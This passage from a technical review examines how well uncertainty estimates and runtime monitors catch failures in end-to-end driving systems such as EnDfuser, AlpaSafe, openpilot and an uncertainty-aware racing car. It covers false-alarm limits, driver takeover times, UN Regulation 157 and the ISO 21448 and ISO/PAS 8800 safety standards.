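The rule reduced collisions in both tests but raised the driving score only on LAV, by 1.7 points. That gain is about 1.4 standard errors if the 27 runs per setting are independent, but they came from only three trained networks. Wintel and colleagues also made the car drive more slowly without the rule. Driving more slowly could raise the score by a similar amount but caused more timeouts, so they conclude that the rule tends to make the car brake in dangerous situations.

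How often it brakes is unclear. According to the paper, the variance exceeded 0.4, the threshold in the table, in fewer than 0.001% of about 700,000 frames. That would be fewer than seven frames in 36 drives, too few to change the driving noticeably. The intended figure may be a fraction of 0.001, or about 700 frames.

They also inspected the 100 most uncertain moments of one Longest6 evaluation. Other road users were involved in 83 of them, and the remaining 17 had no visible cause. Only seven included a collision and nine more included unsafe behaviour, such as cutting into traffic, so an alarm for these 100 moments would have been unnecessary in 84 cases. At the average rates, an evaluation contains nearly 60 collisions, so the alarm would have caught only about one in eight.

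### Distance from the human path as a stand-in for failure

Many monitors are given an easier test than EnDfuser's. They have to detect plans that deviate from the path a human drove. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines monitors for the planner VAD. It counts a plan as a failure if its average distance from the human path over three seconds exceeds 2 metres, or if it adds a collision. A monitor that measured how unusual the planner's bird's-eye-view features were had an AUROC of 0.53. In some of the tests, simple inputs such as the car's speed, its planned path and the navigation command did better than the planner's internal features. Errors in heading are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a monitor can score well on them by recognising turns. The navigation command alone had an AUROC of 0.795 for these errors.

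Plans can be closer to the human path in drives that end in a crash than in drives that succeed. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) compares plans from closed-loop drives with human paths. The median distance was 1.2 metres in drives that ended in a collision and 2.0 metres in completed drives. Adjusting the plans by centimetres raised the closed-loop scores of two planners by 16.5 and 9.5 points. An uncertainty measure that ranks displacement errors perfectly could therefore still miss the plans that lead to crashes.

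*Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) avoids this problem by training its monitor on closed-loop failures. The monitor uses the planner's internal representations of road users, the car and the road, and the paper reports better discrimination and earlier warnings than with the other monitors tested.

Uncertainty about what the cameras detect would also miss many failures. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) analyses simulated collisions of the planner DiffusionDrive. In 95.9% of them, the planner had detected the other road user beforehand and still hit it. This limits what to expect from designs such as *SUPER-AD* (2025), which passes the aleatoric uncertainty of a bird's-eye-view map to the planner. SUPER-AD also uses a lane-following term to improve its plans, and its driving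 scores measure the quality of those plans, not whether high uncertainty precedes a failure. Driving scores have the same limitation for *DriveMind* (2026), a planner that keeps several interpretations of a scene and tracks the entropy of their weights.

### Choosing among a vision-language-action model's paths

Vision-language-action models combine camera perception with the reasoning of a large vision-language model, and many output a trajectory. Alpamayo 1.5, which has 10 billion parameters, can generate several paths for one scene, but according to *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), the released version provides no confidence or likelihood for ranking them.

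Wang, Guo and Shi (2026), in *AlpaSafe*, added such a ranking. They had Alpamayo propose eight paths at three moments in each of 525 simulated scenes, then simulated the outcome of each path. Of the 12,600 drives, 289 included an at-fault collision, and in 496 the car left the road. They trained a small network, with 1.7 million parameters, to predict these outcomes from the path and one of Alpamayo's internal vectors. It discards a path if another is at least as good on both predicted risks and better on one, then picks the remaining path with the highest score.

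This selection rule lowered the rate of collisions and road departures to 4.93%, from 6.41% when the car took the first path and 6.10% when it took a random one. The selection takes 0.75 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues tested each scene with a network that had not trained on it, but they adopted the rule after analysing outcomes from the same scenes. They call the comparison exploratory.

The predicted risks are not calibrated. Because collisions were rare, each one was given about 43 times as much weight in training as a drive without one. Even a perfectly trained network would report a risk of about 50% for a path whose true risk is 2.3%. The weighting does not change the order of the paths, and the selection depends only on that order.

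AlpaSafe always selects one of its eight paths and gives no warning when all of them are bad. A warning would probably be valuable, because much of the danger comes from the situation rather than the choice of path. In its data, the simulator's score, which runs from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.24 between situations but only 0.075 among the eight paths within a situation. The network predicts a situation's average score during training, but the selection rule does not use this prediction, and the published comparison does not test it as an alarm.

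*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) instead monitors whether the path matches the manoeuvre described in the model's own written reasoning. A planned left turn into oncoming traffic would pass this check if the reasoning also described a left turn.

### Separating choice from ignorance

Several good paths make the predicted density wide even when nothing is wrong, as with a steering mixture at a fork, and the effect grows with the length of the prediction. Suppose a car is equally likely to turn left or right at a junction, and after three seconds the two paths are 16 metres apart, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The variance along the line between them is 64 + 1 = 65 square metres. On an unfamiliar road with only one possible path, a standard deviation of 3 metres gives a variance of 9 square metres. An alarm based on total variance would therefore score the harmless junction about seven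 times as high as the unfamiliar road.

*MDN-VJEPA* (2026) splits the variance into the spread around each path and the distance between paths. In the example, the spread around each path is 1 at the junction and 9 on the unfamiliar road, so an alarm using only this spread would rank them correctly. But according to the paper, the split does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because both parts come from one trained network. If that network is wrong about a scene, the spread around its paths can still be small.

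The terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" cause confusion in trajectory prediction. *From Goals, Waypoints & Paths To Long Term Human Trajectory Forecasting* (2020) calls uncertainty about a pedestrian's destination epistemic and uncertainty about the route to it aleatoric. But if epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more data could reduce, much of the uncertainty about the destination is aleatoric too.

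With an ensemble, one can measure ignorance as disagreement between whole densities. *Stochasticity in Motion* (2024) subtracts the average entropy of the single models from the entropy of their combined density, the same difference that Michelmore and colleagues used for steering classes. Path densities have no simple formula for it, so one estimates it from samples. Draw $N$ paths $y_n$, each from a randomly chosen network $k_n$ out of $K$, and calculate

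$$I\approx\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\log q_{k_n}(y_n)-\log\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}q_j(y_n)\right].$$

The result is zero if two networks both give each turn a probability of 50%, with the same spread around it, and about 0.37 if one gives the left turn 90% and the other gives it 10%. The true value never exceeds $\log K$, so a few very narrow densities cannot inflate it the way they can inflate the variance of log-likelihoods.

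Drawing more paths from a single diffusion or vision-language-action model does not measure epistemic uncertainty, because variation between the outputs of one fixed model is mainly aleatoric, as *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues. Its method perturbs a trained model and measures how much the predicted actions differ, which avoids training an ensemble. The published tests use the robot benchmark LIBERO-PRO, not driving. Disagreement can also miss hidden dangers. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) notes that the members of an ensemble trained to predict the next sensor readings may agree completely while another vehicle is out of sight.

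Ignoring all aleatoric uncertainty would remove some justified warnings. A car that can pass an obstacle on either side only has to choose one. But if an oncoming vehicle might turn across its path, slowing down is sensible, even though more training data may not resolve that uncertainty either. A warning is justified if the chosen path conflicts with something the other vehicle might plausibly do.

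## From a warning to an action in a real car

A car can respond to high uncertainty by slowing down, stopping, switching to another controller or alerting the driver. The responses differ in how much warning they need and how many false alarms they can bear:

| Response | Warning needed | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Any amount helps | A short delay, or a hazard if traffic follows closely |
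| Stop | The full braking distance | A blocked lane and a risk of being hit from behind |
| Switch controllers | Very little, if the other controller is already running | Worse driving, if the other controller is more cautious or less capable |
| Alert the driver | Time to take over and then correct the problem | Annoyance, and eventually a driver who ignores the alarm |

A car can also combine responses. In CARLA experiments by Michelmore and colleagues, the car first slowed and then stopped as confidence fell. Switching to a second controller is the fastest response, but that controller may make the same mistake if it relies on the same camera images. Liu and colleagues avoided an alarm threshold by using uncertainty to weight successive steering predictions.

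comma.ai, the company behind the driver-assistance software openpilot, set an explicit limit when it developed a forward collision warning. It accepted one false warning for every two correct ones, because drivers distrust or turn off a system that raises too many. A warning counted as false if the driver did not brake after it. This limit corresponds to a precision of 67%. On the highway benchmark, a detector that caught 80% of the steering errors of 5° or more could meet it only by flagging at most 0.7% of the acceptable frames.

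An alarm that ends automated driving has to be much rarer. comma.ai's goal for openpilot 1.0 is an average of 1,000 hours between unplanned disengagements, which is 72 million frames at 20 camera frames a second. Even if nothing else caused a disengagement, a detector could raise only one false alarm in that many frames on average. The detectors tested in simulators raised false alarms far more often, and some flagged more than a quarter of normal frames.

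### Three seconds at two speeds

Three seconds was the longest warning that Grewal and colleagues tested in their simulator. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), a car covers about 40 metres in that time, and at 70 mph (31.3 metres per second) about 94 metres. Suppose there is a stationary obstacle at that distance. If the car brakes at a constant rate $a$ after a delay $t_d$, it needs a distance of

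$$d=v\,t_d+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. Hard braking on a dry road reaches about 7 m/s², and 4 m/s² is firm but controlled.

| Response | Distance needed at 30 mph (40 m available) | Distance needed at 70 mph (94 m available) |
|---|---|---|
| Car brakes hard at once | 13 m | 70 m |
| Car brakes at 4 m/s² at once | 22 m | 122 m |
| Driver brakes hard after 2.7 seconds | 49 m | 154 m |

At 30 mph, the car can stop comfortably if it responds to the warning automatically. At 70 mph, it has to brake hard, because with controlled braking it would still be travelling at about 34 mph when it reached the obstacle. If the car relies on a driver who needs 2.7 seconds to respond, it hits the obstacle at either speed.

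Correcting a drift out of the lane takes less time than stopping, so three seconds may be enough for a driver whose hands are already on the wheel. But the calculation also depends on the alarm sounding three seconds ahead. In the Udacity crashes that Michelmore and colleagues listed, the clearest peak in uncertainty came as late as 1.2 seconds before the crash.

### How long drivers take to respond

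The delay of 2.7 seconds is roughly the average in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone or tablet. An average is a poor basis for a safety margin, because many drivers take longer. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), drivers who resumed control without urgency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

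A driver who has taken the wheel may also not drive well at first. In a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after automation handed back control.

UN Regulation No. 157 allows for much longer delays than three seconds. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which let the driver stop watching the road on motorways and similar roads. When such a system reaches its limits, it asks the driver to take over (a "transition demand") and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally a controlled stop, decelerating at no more than 4 m/s². It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before beginning the manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure. It may brake harder if a collision is imminent.

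If a handover to the driver takes ten seconds, a car at 70 mph travels 313 metres before it is complete. A three-second warning of a steering failure would therefore leave the car driving itself for seven seconds after its steering was expected to fail. An uncertainty signal could start the handover only if something else could steer the car in the meantime, or if the signal came much earlier. Gradual changes such as thickening fog might allow an earlier signal, but an unusual junction that comes into view 100 metres ahead would not.

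### What openpilot does with its confidence

openpilot steers, accelerates and brakes in more than 300 car models, but the driver has to supervise it all the time. comma.ai's post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* lists three principles: the driver must always pay attention, the driver must be able to retake control immediately, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. Version 0.11, from early 2026, is a useful test case because it runs in customers' cars and displays its confidence to the driver.

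The network estimates the spread of many of its own outputs. According to kvynlim (2026), in *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, an independent study of the code, the older single network gave standard deviations for its predicted path, lane lines, road edges and vehicles ahead. Its successor consists of a vision network and a small driving network, and the driving network's training uses five alternative hypotheses and a Laplace distribution whose width depends on the input. For an outcome $y$, a predicted centre $\mu$ and a width $b$, the Laplace loss is

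$$\frac{|y-\mu|}{b}+\log(2b).$$

It works like the loss of a Gaussian output layer, but it doesn't square errors, so large ones count less. The five hypotheses allow for several possible paths, much like the components of a mixture network.

openpilot also predicts whether the driver will intervene. In the public code of the later 0.9 releases, the network outputs the probabilities that the driver will brake, accelerate or override the steering within 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds. The code combines them as though they were independent:

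$$p_{\text{any}}=1-(1-p_{\text{brake}})(1-p_{\text{gas}})(1-p_{\text{steer}}).$$

Probabilities of 1%, 1% and 3% give a combined probability of 4.9%. The code then calculates the probability of an intervention in each two-second slice, given no earlier intervention. If the chance is 2% within two seconds and 5% within four, the probability for the second slice is 0.03/0.98, or 3.1%. Finally, the code averages five forecasts of the current slice, made between zero and eight seconds earlier, and converts the average into green, yellow or red.

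This averaging steadies the display but delays its response to sudden danger. If four older risk forecasts are 1% and the newest is 50%, the average is only 10.8%.

On the comma four, a windscreen-mounted device that comma.ai launched in late 2025, a ball rises and turns green as confidence increases. The release post *openpilot 0.11* does not explain how the software calculates the ball's height. It also describes a separate display, the steering arc, which grows as the car approaches the limit of the steering force or sideways acceleration available to openpilot. The arc can warn that a bend is too tight for the system even when the network has high confidence about the road ahead.

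### Does low confidence change how openpilot drives?

According to kvynlim, the driving network passes a desired curvature and acceleration to conventional controllers, which turn them into commands for the car. This control path does not use the predicted spread or the confidence colour. Low confidence therefore changes what the driver sees, but there is no sign that it makes the car slow down or steer differently.

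A related prediction does affect the car's speed. Since version 0.9.8, the model has been able to limit acceleration in openpilot's standard "Chill" mode, according to the release notes in *github commaai/openpilot v0.9.8*. It does this by predicting when a human driver would press the accelerator or brake, which is a matter of normal driving behaviour rather than uncertainty.

A separate microcontroller checks every command and blocks those that exceed fixed limits, which don't depend on the network. At the maximum permitted steering, kvynlim reports, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. A driver who needed 2.7 seconds to react would be far too late, so the safety concept depends on constant attention. Some system problems, such as a temporary lag, start a three-second countdown, after which openpilot disengages unless the problem clears. The triggers comma.ai names for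 this countdown do not include model uncertainty.

### Predicting interventions is not the same as predicting errors

Drivers take over for many reasons. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) examined the disengagement reports that companies testing automated vehicles in California filed for 2022 and 2023. Professional test drivers initiated an average of 86% of the disengagements, in some cases only out of caution. openpilot's customers may also intervene to leave the motorway or overtake, while a steering error that no driver notices produces no intervention to learn from. A network could therefore predict interventions perfectly and still be mediocre at detecting steering errors.

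The display could also miss most interventions even if it were well calibrated. A designer in openpilot's user community, typedbyhumans, answered a comma.ai design challenge by attaching expected disengagement rates to three colours. The best level meant less than one disengagement in ten minutes, the middle level meant one every few minutes or more, and red meant one within seconds. Suppose a driver spends 90 of 100 hours in the best level, at its limit of one intervention every ten minutes, and the other ten hours in the middle level, with one every three minutes. The rates match the labels, but 540 of the 740 interventions, or 73%, happen while the display shows the best level.

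comma.ai could publish such counts from its own fleet data, but the 0.11 release post gives no figures on how often low confidence precedes an intervention. It reports instead that users of the test version chose the mode with end-to-end speed control more often than before. That is evidence about the driving and not about the warning. The nearest evidence on detection comes from research on an attack in which a manipulated patch of road surface misleads openpilot's lane centring. A confidence score from the perception module responded sensitively to the patch, but a deliberate attack says little about ordinary steering errors.

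Drivers also have to know how to respond to the signal. After trying several designs, typedbyhumans concluded that a screen border that changed from green to yellow to red did not show drivers what to do next, and that a more detailed dial was too complex.

### A racing car that slows down when uncertain

Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) use uncertainty to directly control the speed of a driverless racing car in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*. The car follows a track marked by traffic cones. One network classifies the layout ahead as straight or as an easy, medium or hard bend to the left or right, while a separate planner chooses the path. The uncertainty therefore applies to the track classification and provides no evidence about steering regression.

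The classifier is a random-set neural network, which can assign belief to sets of classes as well as to single ones. For example, if it assigns 0.6 to "medium left" and 0.4 to the set "medium or hard left", splitting the 0.4 equally between the two classes gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The uncertainty signal is the entropy of these probabilities, here 0.72 bits.

The network was right on 75.5% of 184 test images, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary network and 56.5% for a Bayesian one. Its entropy tended to be higher on 268 deliberately confusing images, which showed fallen cones, randomly placed cones or ambiguous turns.

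Five levels of entropy determined the speed. The paper gives the unit as nats in one place, but seven classes allow at most 1.95 nats, so the thresholds must be in bits, where the maximum is 2.81. An entropy of $H$ bits is equivalent to a choice between $2^H$ equally likely layouts:

| Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of equally likely layouts | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | Fewer than 4.6 | As requested |
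| 2.2 to 2.3 | 4.6 to 4.9 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 4.9 to 5.3 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 5.3 to 6.1 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | More than 6.1 | Throttle cut, to stop the car |

The car therefore keeps its full requested speed until the network's probabilities are spread almost evenly across the classes. If the network gave a hard left and a hard right a probability of one half each, the entropy would be 1 bit and the car would not slow down. As with the steering classes in the Udacity experiments, entropy doesn't account for how different the classes are, so a more dangerous error can lead to a smaller reduction in speed. In the tests, hard right bends misclassified as easy left ones had an average entropy of 2.31, enough to reduce speed to 80%. Those misclassified as medium right bends, a much less dangerous error, had an average of 2.45, which reduces speed to 60%.

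Manchingal and colleagues show speed traces from two drives. On a regular track, the car followed the planner's requested speed closely for the first 35 seconds, then slowed in the more complex turns and nearly stopped several times. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, it drove far below the requested speed for long stretches. The response clearly worked in the engineering sense that a live camera signal changed the commands to the wheels.

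The paper doesn't show whether the speed control made the car safer. It doesn't compare how often the car left the track with and without the control, or count slowdowns where nothing was wrong. It concludes that the car slowed "only when and exactly where the model is least confident", but any rule that lowers speed as entropy rises would do that, even if entropy were unrelated to errors. On a public road, near-stops like those on the regular track would be a serious problem for the traffic behind.

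### What the safety standards require

A network can misread a road even when its hardware and software work as designed. The older functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, does not cover this case well because it deals with hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses such failures. It requires manufacturers to identify the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, reduce the resulting risk, test in known and unknown scenarios, and keep monitoring vehicles after release.

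ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this approach to AI components in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements specific to the AI system, control over the training data, testing, and an assurance argument, which is a structured case that the evidence supports the safety claims. It also covers measures during operation, which can include a runtime monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs or high uncertainty.

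Neither standard accepts a model's own uncertainty as sufficient evidence of safety. Both leave the choice of technique to the manufacturer, who has to justify it. For an uncertainty alarm, the manufacturer would have to show what share of dangerous errors it catches, how early it catches them, how often it sounds without cause, and whether the car's response reduces the risk. Calibrated intervals would not establish any of these. The manufacturer would also have to consider faults that affect both the steering and the alarm. If the network's features leave out an obstacle, the steering angle and its uncertainty may both look normal, which is a reason to add a monitor that uses another sensor or a separately developed model.

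To show with 95% confidence that an alarm misses fewer than 1% of failures, a manufacturer would have to test it on 299 independent failures without a miss, since $0.99^{299}\approx0.05$. Grewal and colleagues had 265 failures, all in one simulator, and their best ensembles missed about 4% to 6% of them on average.
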